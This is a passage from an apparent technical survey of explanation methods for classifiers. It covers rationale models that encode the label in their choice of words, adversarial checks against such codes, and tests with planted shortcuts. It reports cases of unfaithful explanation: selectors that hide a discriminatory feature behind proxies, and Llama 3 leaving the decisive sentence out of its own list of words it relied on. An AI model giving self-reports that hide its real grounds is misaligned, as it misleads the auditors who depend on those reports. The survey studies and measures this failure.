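Text is a harder case because replacing "gorgeous" with "pretty", or blanking it out, is a jump from one embedding to another. A gradient can still provide a shortlist of words to test. In a 1,000-word document, a developer can rank the words with one backward pass and then delete the top ten one at a time, which takes ten more runs instead of a thousand. That is reasonable for developers debugging their own model. An auditor who suspects that someone has tampered with the gradients should do all thousand runs, because Wang and colleagues' merged model would have kept the important words off the shortlist.

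## Whether a guaranteed rationale shows why the prediction was made

A rationale model guarantees, as no gradient score does, that changing the unselected words can't change the prediction as long as the mask stays the same. But the selector that produces the mask receives the whole text. If it computes the answer first and then selects words to match, the rationale reveals almost nothing about how the model reached the answer, even though the guarantee still holds.

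### A selector that has already made the prediction

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model whose rationale encodes the prediction without showing why it was made. An ordinary classifier predicts sentiment from the whole text. A selector then picks the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A predictor learns to reproduce the classifier's answer from the selected words, and it only has to count them to do so.

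For the six-word beer review, the rationale would be "Pours" for a positive prediction and "Pours gorgeous" for a negative one. The model is as accurate as the classifier inside it, and its rationales are short, connected and sufficient. Lei and colleagues' penalties would even favor them. "Pours" has one word and one transition, so its penalty is $3\lambda_1$, compared with $7\lambda_1$ for "gorgeous ruby red".

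Few readers would accept "Pours" as a reason, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a version that is harder to spot. If the hidden classifier predicts positive, the selector picks the three most positive words in the text, and if it predicts negative, the three most negative. If a review praises a beer's color and complains about its thin head, the rationale will be the praise or the complaint, depending on the prediction. Either looks like a good reason, but the selector chose it to match a prediction that an opaque classifier had already made.

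A designer can also hide the classifier by training one new selector to imitate the classifier and the old selector together. The resulting model has the same two parts as any other rationale model. Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible selector could learn to do this in ordinary training, without anyone designing it to.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proposes a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose the words. This was meant to improve accuracy, but the paper acknowledges that such a selector can more easily encode the label in what it selects, for example by choosing "." for positive texts and "," for negative ones.

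### How much information a mask can carry

Limits on a rationale's form reduce the number of masks available for such a code. If the selector can choose among $N$ masks, its choice can carry up to $\log_2 N$ bits. For a 100-word text:

| Allowed masks | Number of masks | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any ten words | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ | 44 |
| One run of one to ten words | 955 | 9.9 |
| Any single word | 100 | 6.6 |
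| One run of exactly ten words | 91 | 6.5 |
| One run of exactly 99 words | 2 | 1 |
| Always the first ten words | 1 | 0 |

Requiring ten adjacent words instead of any ten removes more than 37 of the 44 bits, but a positive or negative label needs only one. With 91 windows, the selector could pass on a probability to about the nearest percentage point. Even a selector that must keep 99 of the 100 words in one run can signal the label by dropping either the first word or the last. The mask can't carry any signal only if it is the same for every text, which means the selector no longer selects anything.

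These are upper limits on what a code could carry, and they don't show that trained models use one. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give an example of a model that does. They trained L2X, a jointly trained selector and predictor, on images of handwritten digits, letting it select one pixel per image. It classified 96% of the images correctly. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit, but the choice of which of the 784 pixels to select can carry 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

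They also prove that the training objective rewards this. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and every additional selected feature raises the penalty. The best jointly trained model then selects at most one feature per input, because the selector can classify the input itself and indicate the class by selecting the feature assigned to it. Training may not reach this optimum, but the length penalty that developers add to make rationales readable still pushes the model towards encoding.

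### Changing a word that shouldn't matter

Even if people can't inspect how a selector works, they might learn to predict which words it selects. Zheng and colleagues tested this on film-review sentences from SST with two models, HardKuma and one by Lei and colleagues. Both models selected about a quarter of the words.

The team replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a near-synonym, such as "piece" with "slice". A language model proposed 30 words that fit the sentence, and the replacement also had to appear as a synonym in a dictionary database. In a check of 100 replacements, people judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that in all 91 the same rationale would still support the prediction. The team then counted how often the selection changed, using only cases where the model's prediction stayed the same:

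| | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements that changed the rationale | 22.6% | 33.5% |
| Share of changes at the replaced word itself | 78.3% | 29.6% |

HardKuma was more accurate (47.3% against 43.3%) but less stable. Most of its changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. The changes were also spread over most sentences rather than concentrated in a few fragile ones.

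Part of HardKuma's instability may come from the team's decision to treat every nonzero mask entry as selected. The entries can be fractions, so a shift from 0 to 0.05 counted as a change.

In a small user study, graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten of a model's real selections. They then saw sentences before and after a replacement and matched each version with its rationale. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, where guessing would average 40. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in six, so the study gives no good evidence that the students had learned the selector's rule. With only 80 pairs, it also can't rule out that they had learned a little.

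These results show that the rationales depend on details of the text that are outside the rationales and that people couldn't identify. They don't demonstrate encoding, because a selector that chose words only as evidence could still switch between two equally good ones.

### An opponent that reads the leftover text

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* had already described this kind of failure in 2019 and called it degeneration. In its example, the rationale is the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. The paper's key observation is that such a selector leaves all the real evidence outside the rationale, so a model given only the unselected words should still be able to predict the label.

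The remedy is to train an opponent that does exactly this. If $L_p$ is the predictor's loss and $L_c$ the opponent's, the selector pays an extra penalty of

$$\max\{L_p - L_c + h,\ 0\}$$

where $h$ is the required gap between the two losses. Take two equally common classes and $h = 0.5$. With the first-or-last-word code, both the predictor and the opponent can reach a loss of zero, so the penalty is 0.5. If the rationale contains all the evidence, the opponent can only guess. Its loss is then $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the penalty disappears.

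For the review of the beer "like swamp water", the paper's label-predicting selector chose only ". looks", "no" and "no". With the opponent added, the rationale became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The paper proves that any selection scheme that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact is a global optimum of the new objective.

Zheng and colleagues think adding an opponent is not enough. The selector can pick all the real evidence and add the first one or two words as a code. The opponent then has no evidence left, while the predictor can ignore the evidence and count the opening words. Including the real evidence would even help to disguise the problem, because it makes the rationale look more reasonable.

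However, their particular code would fail against a good enough opponent. The 2019 paper's formula leaves a zero in the unselected text in place of each selected word, so the opponent could detect whether one or two words were missing at the start, and the penalty would return.

A counterexample from Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, is harder to dismiss, because the gaps don't help the opponent. The idea is to use the word "The" as a code for negation, and four reviews are enough to build it:

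| Review | Label | Rationale | Leftover text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was good | positive | good | The movie was _ |
| The movie was bad | negative | bad | The movie was _ |
| The movie was not good | negative | The, good | _ movie was not _ |
| The movie was not bad | positive | The, bad | _ movie was not _ |

The four rationales are all different, so the predictor can label every review correctly. Each leftover text occurs once with each label, so the opponent can't beat chance. Yet the rationales never include "not", and the selected words are uninformative by themselves, since "The" and "good" each occur in one positive and one negative review. The scheme is sufficient and comprehensive, so it is a solution under the 2019 theorem.

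Contiguity does help in this case, because a transition penalty would favor the honest rationale, "not good", which makes only one transition. "The" and "good" are at opposite ends of the sentence and make two. Wäldchen and colleagues claim that any proof has to deal with such codes, but not that they are likely in practice.

### Locked into a poor choice

Encoding can start by accident, even if the selector hasn't yet mastered the task. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model had to judge a beer's smell, and people had marked "stale cereal grains dominate" as the evidence. The model selected only a hyphen as its rationale, and its negative prediction was correct.

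Suppose that hyphens are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but that early in training the selector happens to pick them in 60% of negative reviews and 40% of positive ones. A selected hyphen now predicts a negative label, and the predictor learns this. Picking hyphens in negative reviews then lowers the error, so the selector does it more often, which makes a selected hyphen even more predictive. Neither the selector nor the predictor can lower the error by changing alone. If the selector switched to "stale cereal", the predictor wouldn't yet have learned that the phrase indicates a negative review.

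The problem is worse because the predictor learns faster than the selector. In the paper's experiments, rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. The paper proposes that both parts share the network that processes the text, so that they learn at the same speed. This raised agreement with human rationales by up to 10.3% over earlier methods. The paper also proves that the shared network can't reliably classify uninformative rationales, but the proof assumes that training has reached the optimum, and the problem arises because training may not reach it.

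In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a predictor that has learned a private code may do well on rationales but badly on the full text, even though the full text contains more evidence. Across five models trained on hotel reviews, those whose predictors did better on full texts also had rationales closer to the human ones. Anyone with access to the predictor can check for this sign by comparing its performance on rationales and full texts.

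To fix this, they add a separate classifier, trained on full texts and then frozen, which must also predict the label from the rationale. Because it never trains on the selector's output, it can't learn the code. They argue that the 2019 opponent doesn't provide this protection, because it forces evidence into the rationale without removing noise and trains alongside a selector that may already have gone wrong.

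In the hyphen example, the selector creates a correlation that doesn't exist in the data. Other spurious correlations are already in the data, such as the one between the hospital name and the label in Dai and Goebel's radiology example. A frozen classifier trained on the same data would also rely on these, since they hold in full texts too. A rationale that reveals such a correlation is working as intended, whereas a hyphen reveals only a correlation that the model created.

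### Measuring whether a selector encodes

Jethani and colleagues proposed a direct test called EVAL-X. They train a separate evaluator to predict the label from random subsets of the features, including each feature with 50% probability regardless of the input. The evaluator therefore can't learn that a particular selection means a particular class. Given only "Pours", it would predict roughly the average rating, so the one-word code would fail the test.

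The disguised code is much harder to catch. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) picked words from each text by how much more likely they were under the model's predicted label, using nothing else from the model. Given ten of these tokens per movie review, EVAL-X predicted the model's answer 83.7% of the time, well enough for the selections to escape detection.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, explain why by giving encoding a precise definition. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v = a$ their values, and $E_v = 1$ the event that the selector chose exactly that set. A selector encodes if, for some selections that really occur,

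$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

In words, the fact that the selector chose these features is informative about the label $y$ beyond what the features themselves contain.

In one of their examples, the input is three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 when $c = 1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 when $c = 0$. Suppose the selector shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. Overall, $a$ matches the label 70% of the time, since it is irrelevant half the time. But when the selector shows $a$, it matches 90% of the time, because showing $a$ reveals that $c = 1$.

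EVAL-X scores a selector by the average log-probability that its features alone give to the true label, so scores closer to zero are better:

| What the selector shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, plus whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters | No | −0.33 |
| Whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 |

The best selector doesn't encode, and Puli and colleagues prove that no selector with the highest possible EVAL-X score does. But if the rationale may contain only one feature, the selector in the top row is ruled out and the encoding selector scores highest.

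This matters for every model with a tight length limit, because when the evidence doesn't fit within the limit, leaving out the switch can be the best the model can do. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to avoid encoding by training the selector against an evaluator like the one in EVAL-X. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a similar simulation, its selections matched the encoding pattern on at least 80% of inputs. They also limited it to one patch in an image task where the switch was a color that determined which of two animal photographs set the label, and its selections matched the encoding pattern on every image.

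The paper's own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X. The penalty is a weight times the information that the selector's choice gives about the label once the selected values are known. That information is about 0.10 for the encoding selector in the table, so the paper's weight of 20 lowers its score from −0.44 to about −2.5. The theorem guarantees that a large enough weight correctly ranks any given pair of encoding and non-encoding selectors, but it doesn't give one weight that works for all pairs. Estimating the information also requires training more models, which can be wrong.

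They also applied the score to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, which had to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and list every word it relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that actually described the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Llama 3 had no separate predictor restricted to the listed words, so the result concerns its self-reports, but the omission is the same as in the coin example.

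### Making encoding fail

Wäldchen and colleagues try to prevent encoding with a game between three models. A classifier, Arthur, receives a small piece of the input. The piece comes either from Merlin, a selector trained to help Arthur find the right class, or from Morgana, a selector trained to make Arthur choose the wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't show which selector sent the piece, and Arthur can answer "don't know" instead of choosing a class.

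This breaks Zheng and colleagues' one-or-two-word code, which worked only because nobody else was choosing the words. If Arthur treats two opening words as a sign of a negative review, Morgana can always fool him by sending the two opening words of any positive review. The disguised code fails whenever a review contains both praise and complaints, since Morgana can pick the three most negative words from a positive review.

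The guarantee concerns precision: if Merlin selects a piece from one input, how likely is another input containing that piece to have the same class? Let $\epsilon_c$ be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails with Merlin's help, and $\epsilon_s$ the share on which Morgana succeeds, taking the worse class each time. With two equally common classes, the average precision is at least

$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{k\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + k\,\epsilon_s}$$

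Anyone can measure both error rates on test data. If both are 5% and $k = 1$, the precision is at least 90%. With $k = 10$, the bound drops to about 60%.

The guarantee therefore depends on $k$, which is a ratio. Its denominator is how often Morgana finds a misleading piece, relative to how often Merlin finds a helpful one. Its numerator measures a kind of correlation in the data, where features spread across many pictures in one class are concentrated in a few pictures in the other. For example, suppose class A has six pictures of one fish each, and class B has a single picture of the same six fish. Each fish occurs once in each class, so no fish is informative. But if Arthur takes any fish to mean class A, Morgana can use a fish to mislead him on only one picture.

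Wäldchen and colleagues can't compute this correlation for real datasets and assume that it is small, but they prove that it is at most the number of pieces that can be selected from one input. This number is much smaller when the pieces must be connected. For ten adjacent words out of 100, it is 91. If Morgana is as good as Merlin and $\epsilon_c$ is 5%, a precision of 90% is then certain when Morgana succeeds on fewer than about one text in 1,800, which is a demanding but testable condition. For ten freely chosen words, the limit would be about one text in 300 trillion.

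Their most practical experiment was on hiring. They trained the classifier to accept only men, using census data with 12 facts about each person. Merlin could send the classifier one fact and was penalized for sending "sex". Without the adversary, Morgana, Merlin learned to send "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the classifier kept discriminating but the rationales didn't show it. With Morgana in training, Merlin went back to sending "sex". When they raised the penalty further, Merlin hid "sex" again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the classifier could no longer reliably discriminate.

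An auditor could use the same method on a company's classifier by bringing a separate Morgana, provided it is as capable as the company's Merlin. With few features, the auditor can try every selection. Fourteen features, for example, have only 3,432 sets of seven. The method guarantees that the selected fact is informative, but people still have to decide whether using it is acceptable. The team had removed marital status and relationship from the census data because both correlate strongly with sex. When the team left these features in, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex.

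In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) change what the predictor receives in place of unselected features. They first prove that a fixed replacement, such as zero, rewards encoding whenever one feature determines which others matter. Suppose a café's profit depends on hot drinks when the temperature is below 20 degrees and on cold drinks otherwise. The selector can leave out the temperature on every cool day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means "cool". The rationale gets shorter and accuracy stays the same. If 80% of days are cool, a model can omit the temperature on at least 80% of days in this way.

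Hide&Seek instead fills the gaps with random values from the data, so a missing temperature looks like a real one. On artificial data with a switch that was on half the time, its median run identified the switch as important in 100% of cases. INVASE, which uses zeros, did so in about 51%, so it failed almost exactly as often as the theorem allows. Hide&Seek stayed above 99% even when the features were strongly correlated. REAL-X, this time without a one-feature limit, also scored 100%.

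The paper states that encoding becomes impossible if every mask entry is 0 or 1 and the random values follow the data's distribution given the selected features, but this is too strong. (The model itself uses fractional masks and draws each feature independently, so its support is experimental.) In a counterexample with three fair coins again, the label equals $c$. The selector shows $a$ or $b$, choosing one that equals $c$ if it can, and fresh flips replace the other two coins. The predictor receives three values that look like ordinary coin flips, so they don't reveal which one was selected. But the first two values are both 1 with probability 3/8 when $c = 1$ and only 1/8 when $c = 0$. The predictor can therefore reach 62.5% accuracy although the model never selects $c$.

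Training would not push the selector toward this here, since selecting $c$ gives perfect accuracy. But the example shows that even when the mask is completely hidden, a selector can pass on information through the values it picks, as it does with the disguised code.

### What the guarantee was for

Defenders of rationale models can reply that the guarantee only ever covered which words reached the predictor, not why the selector chose them, as Jain and colleagues acknowledged for their own model. On this reading, Zheng and colleagues refuted a claim that careful authors didn't make.

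Zheng and colleagues compare rationale models to ordinary image classifiers. The final layer of an image classifier also receives only a condensed version of the input, a list of numbers that the earlier layers produced. Nobody calls those numbers the explanation, because the layers that produced them are opaque. Zheng and colleagues ask why a rationale from an opaque selector should be different. The natural response is that people can read a rationale, and that this is enough for some purposes.

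One such purpose is checking an answer. A reader shown "stale cereal grains dominate" can judge whether it supports a negative rating for smell without knowing how the selector found it. Search engines are useful in the same way, although few users could explain how they rank results. However, the selector may have left out evidence for the opposite answer, so in a mixed review the phrase supports the prediction but doesn't prove it correct.

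To answer a question about discrimination, an employer may need to show that a model ignored applicants' names. Rationales that contain no names don't show this, because the selector received the names and may have chosen other words because of them. The employer would have to remove the names before the selector receives the text. Then no part of the model could use the names, although other details in the application may still reveal the same information.

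The separate predictor accepts partial texts, so a developer can also test it on words that the selector didn't choose. If it rates "Pours gorgeous" as negative and "Pours" as positive whichever review they come from, the developer has found the code. Finding a disguised code takes more work, because the developer has to search positive reviews for phrases that the predictor rates as negative, as Morgana does.

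## Tests with planted features, fixed lengths and human readers

Readers usually can't check an attribution map or a rationale, because nobody knows what the model relied on. Researchers can get around this by changing the training data so that an accurate model has to rely on a feature they planted.

### Planting the reason for a prediction

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) replace the labels with coin flips, so that nothing in the original inputs predicts them. They then add a cue that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every image labelled positive. A model that ignores the cue can only guess, and its chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right is far below one in $10^{40}$, so a model that reaches that accuracy must be using the cue.

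The coin flips matter because accuracy alone does not show which feature a model uses. An earlier test placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the label, on the assumption that an accurate model must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those images did well on the animal alone, the background alone and both together. A high score for the animal might therefore have been correct.

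A model can also use the absence of a cue. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, the model may call an image negative because the top is empty. The test therefore counts every place where a cue could have been. If $R$ is that region and $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, the region's share of the attribution is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

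and for an accurate model it should be close to 1.

The team trained 100 image classifiers, each on two similar bird species and one of five cues: a watermark, blurring, a brightness change, a hue shift or pixel noise. About 70 of them were more than 95% accurate. The team used these to compare plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its attribution on the regions containing the cue, which covered 40% of the image on average. Random scores would have put 40% there. The other 31% of SHAP's attribution went to pixels that had no connection to the label.

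Performance depended on the cue, and most methods found a watermark's presence more easily than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts "negative" by default unless it detects the watermark. Methods like LIME, which hide parts of the image, can cover up a watermark but can't add a missing one.

The same asymmetry appears inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) scored the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into more interpretable parts. On pairs of texts with a small, known difference, attribution located an inserted sentiment signal fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.792 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its AUROC for deleted signals was only 0.520.

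Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the cue's share of the attribution rises with accuracy during training, as it should if scores reflect the model's growing reliance on the cue. Only SHAP with watermarks showed this consistently. SHAP also gave more credit to more visible watermarks. A debugging tool should do the opposite, since people need the least help with artifacts they can easily see.

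In another experiment, they kept each original label with probability $r$ instead of 0.5, so the birds became partly informative. Suppose $r = 0.7$ and the model is perfect. The birds alone allow at most 70% accuracy. Adding the cue first raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and adding it after the birds raises it from 70% to 100%, so its average gain is 40 points. The birds gain 20 points if added first and nothing if added after the cue, for an average of 10. By this Shapley calculation, the cue deserves at least 80% of the credit, or at least $1.5 - r$ in general. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as they should, and plain gradients stayed in the allowed range for images that had the watermark. For the other cues, none of the methods showed the expected trend.

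The measure behind these numbers adds up absolute values, so a share below 1 isn't always a fault in the method. Suppose the cue contributes 10 to a logit, and each of 1,000 background pixels contributes 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The background's net effect is typically about 0.3, far too small to change a prediction, but its absolute scores also sum to 10. Perfectly accurate scores would then give the cue a share of only 50%. However, the use of absolute values doesn't explain why the scores so often failed to rise with the model's reliance on the cue.

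### A control for eye-catching features

Every accurate model in this test uses the cue, so a method that highlights anything eye-catching would also do well on watermarks. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) add a control for this in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it was informative. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

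The networks did learn to use the informative watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on test images where the watermark was associated with dogs, as in training, but fell to 0.79 when it was not. The attribution maps barely reflected what the networks had learned. With integrated gradients and four other methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to the watermark's area, while whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained at most 3%. Even networks trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted them, and the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

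Clark and colleagues also found that watermarks got much less attribution when small input values represented bright pixels. This fits with how multiplying a gradient by the input favors large input values. Their analysis uses absolute scores, so it doesn't rule out that the signs carry more information. But a developer can't conclude that the network relies on a watermark just because it is highlighted. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which the developer first trains a model that must use a known cue and checks that the chosen method finds it. Given Clark and colleagues' results, the dry run should also include a model that has no reason to use the cue.

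### Look-alike words

Zhou and colleagues tested the gradient methods only on images and rationale models only on text, so their results can't be used to compare the two directly. For the text test, they gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and were the only evidence of the label. They trained Lei and colleagues' model and HardKuma to select between 7% and 15% of the words, without a contiguity penalty because articles are scattered through a text.

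All the models were more than 97% accurate, and all but one selected articles almost perfectly. At short target lengths, nearly every selected word was an article, and at long ones, the rationale included nearly every article. The exception was HardKuma at the shortest length, which tended to select the first few words of a review, including some articles. An equally accurate attention model did far worse, giving articles 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their share of the words.

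In the harder version, which used decoys, the team split each review in half and made the articles depend on the label in only one half. In the other half, they changed all the articles to either "a" or "the" at random. The models were again more than 97% accurate, and their rationales consisted almost entirely of articles. But the rationales included some articles from the random half and left out informative ones, especially with Lei and colleagues' model.

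This follows from the training objective. A single informative article settles the label, so once the rationale contains one, selecting a decoy instead of another informative article doesn't increase the error. The architecture guarantees that the predictor received the decoys but not that it used them. For a reader, selecting a decoy is a worse mistake than selecting an unrelated word, because an article from the wrong half looks like evidence.

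### Planted shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested gradient scores on text. They kept the original examples' labels and added 20% more examples, in which invented words determined the label. The classifier therefore had to learn both the real task and the shortcut. It scored nearly 100% on test texts where the shortcut gave the answer, while a classifier trained only on the original data scored 50%.

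They planted shortcuts of three kinds. In the simplest, one special word gives away the label. In another, that word counts only if a second special word is also present. In the last, the order of two words decides the label. The table gives the share of the shortcut's words that had the highest scores, averaged over two sets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older recurrent network:

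| | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (mask baseline) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
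| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The simplest score, the length of the gradient, was almost perfect on BERT and much worse on the LSTM, while gradient times input showed the reverse pattern. So a developer can't choose a method by its general reputation. A good result with one-word shortcuts also doesn't carry over to longer ones. When the LSTM's label for a toxic comment depended on one word appearing together with another, a reader had to go an average of 26 words down the gradient-length ranking to find both.

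Small implementation choices mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length lowered the share found from nearly 1 to around 0.4, because positive and negative entries cancel. For example, the vector (3, −3) has length 4.2 but an average of 0. For integrated gradients on BERT, a baseline of mask tokens worked better than a baseline of zeros, which gave the same results as gradient times input on all nine datasets.

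This may be because BERT rescales every token's embedding to a standard size before using it. If the team computed gradients before that step, making an embedding longer or shorter would not change the output, so gradient times input, which measures that effect, would be zero. Integrated gradients from zero also varies only the embedding's length, so it would have the same problem even though it satisfies completeness.

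These shortcuts were unusually clean, since the invented words never misled the classifier. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) object that such tests cover only extreme cases, so they used actors' names in film reviews instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on reviews in which one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names occurred in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but inserting the second actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. When an actor's name matched the expected label only 80% of the time and appeared in 0.1% of the reviews, it still lowered accuracy by 4 points. A method that finds a word that always determines the model's prediction may well miss one with such a small effect.

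### Predicting from a fixed amount of text

FRESH, a method from Jain and colleagues, makes scores and rationale models easier to compare by using the scores to select the rationale. It first trains an ordinary classifier on whole texts, then scores each word using a method such as gradients or attention. A simple rule keeps either the top-scoring words or the connected passage with the highest total score. Finally, it trains a new classifier on the extracts alone.

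For the six-word beer review, the scores would select "gorgeous ruby red", and the new classifier would have to predict from those three words. This guarantees that the new classifier's prediction depends only on them, but not that the old classifier, which produced the scores, relied on them. If the old one had relied on "smells", the extract would misrepresent it but would still contain everything the new one received.

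FRESH also avoids one cause of encoding. It selects the words before the new classifier starts training, so that classifier's errors can't influence the selection. The choice of words can still leak information, since the scores used to select them come from the old classifier, which processed the whole text.

The table gives F1 scores at a fixed length for each dataset. For each method, it uses whichever did better, connected passages or scattered words:

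| Dataset | Length kept | Whole text | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH, gradients | FRESH, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Movies (full reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |
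| MultiRC (reading questions) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

With the better scoring method, FRESH beat the jointly trained models on every dataset except AGNews, where it was about level with Lei and colleagues' model. It scored within a point of a model given the whole text on Movies and MultiRC, but 9 points lower on SST. Rationale lengths were set as percentages of the text, so their word counts varied widely. SST sentences average 17 words, so a 20% rationale has three or four words. Full film reviews average 728 words, so a 30% rationale is long, at almost 220 words.

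Requiring connected passages instead of scattered words reduced performance only slightly. With attention scores, the largest drop was 3 points, on AGNews, and connected passages did 2 points better on Evidence Inference.

Much of FRESH's advantage is its reliability. On SST, Lei and colleagues' jointly trained model scored between 0.47 and 0.84 over five random seeds, while FRESH scored between 0.80 and 0.82, so the joint model's best run was slightly better than any FRESH run. The comparison also put the joint models at some disadvantage, because Jain and colleagues had to cut those models' rationales to length.

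LimitedInk, a later joint model by Shen and colleagues, suggests that this weakness isn't inherent. It trains a selector and predictor together for a chosen rationale length. On film reviews it scored 0.90 with 50% of the text, against 0.91 with the whole text. On four other datasets it matched or beat the whole-text score with 30% to 50% of the text. But these results use the best of five lengths for each dataset, and half a text is a long rationale.

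A selection that gives nearly the same accuracy as the whole input isn't necessarily a good one, because almost any other selection might do as well. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) tested this on microscope slides, which pathology software divides into many small tiles. On lung cancer slides, a trained classifier had an AUC of 0.974 with all the tiles, 0.969 with 32 random tiles and 0.954 with 32 tiles chosen by the paper's selector. On prostate slides, the selector's tiles did better than random ones (0.945 against 0.931), but both were well below the 0.989 for the whole slide. Random selections of the same size are therefore a necessary comparison. Jain and colleagues include this comparison in their study of human readers but not in their accuracy table.

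### What readers get from a passage

In that study, three people read each extract from 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC passages. They guessed the label, and rated how easy the text was to read from 1 to 5. A guess counted as correct if the majority was right:

| Extract | Film reviews: correct | Film reviews: readability | MultiRC: correct | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
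| Random, connected | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, connected | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| FRESH, connected | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |

The random extracts show that form alone can make text readable. On film reviews, connected text also helped people guess the label. They were correct 65% of the time with disconnected random text and 84% of the time with a random connected passage. Choosing the passage with FRESH added only another 8 points.

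On MultiRC, connected rationales from Lei and colleagues' model were more readable than random passages but led to fewer correct guesses, 57% against 65%. With 100 texts, each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points, so this 8-point gap and FRESH's 4-point lead over random passages could both be due to chance. Passages marked by people, however, were clearly far more useful than any model's.

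In a 2022 study, Shen and colleagues varied how much of each film review they showed crowdworkers, from 10% to 50%. They replaced the rest with ellipses of random length so that nobody could tell how long the review was. Each person saw a given review only once. The randomly selected text used for comparison had about as many separate pieces as the model's rationales, so neither had the advantage of more continuous text.

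When rationales contained 10% of the text, the model's were no better than random ones. At 20%, people's F1 score was 3 points higher with the model's rationales than with random text, and at 40% it was 10 points higher. Longer rationales added little beyond that. Very short rationales can mislead because they drop the context. In one example, the rationale included the adjective "life-affirming" but omitted the "not" before it.

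The shortest rationale wasn't the most useful, and the best length was longer than the target length of most rationale models. The study used rationales from only one model, for film reviews that the model had classified correctly. It also measured whether people could guess the label, which is easier than understanding why the model chose it.

People may want more than a selection of words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants tried to identify fake reviews with an AI's help, and the vast majority disliked explanations that only highlighted words. A few valued them for quick reading. One participant asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant", which neither scores nor a rationale provides.

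### How the other words disappear

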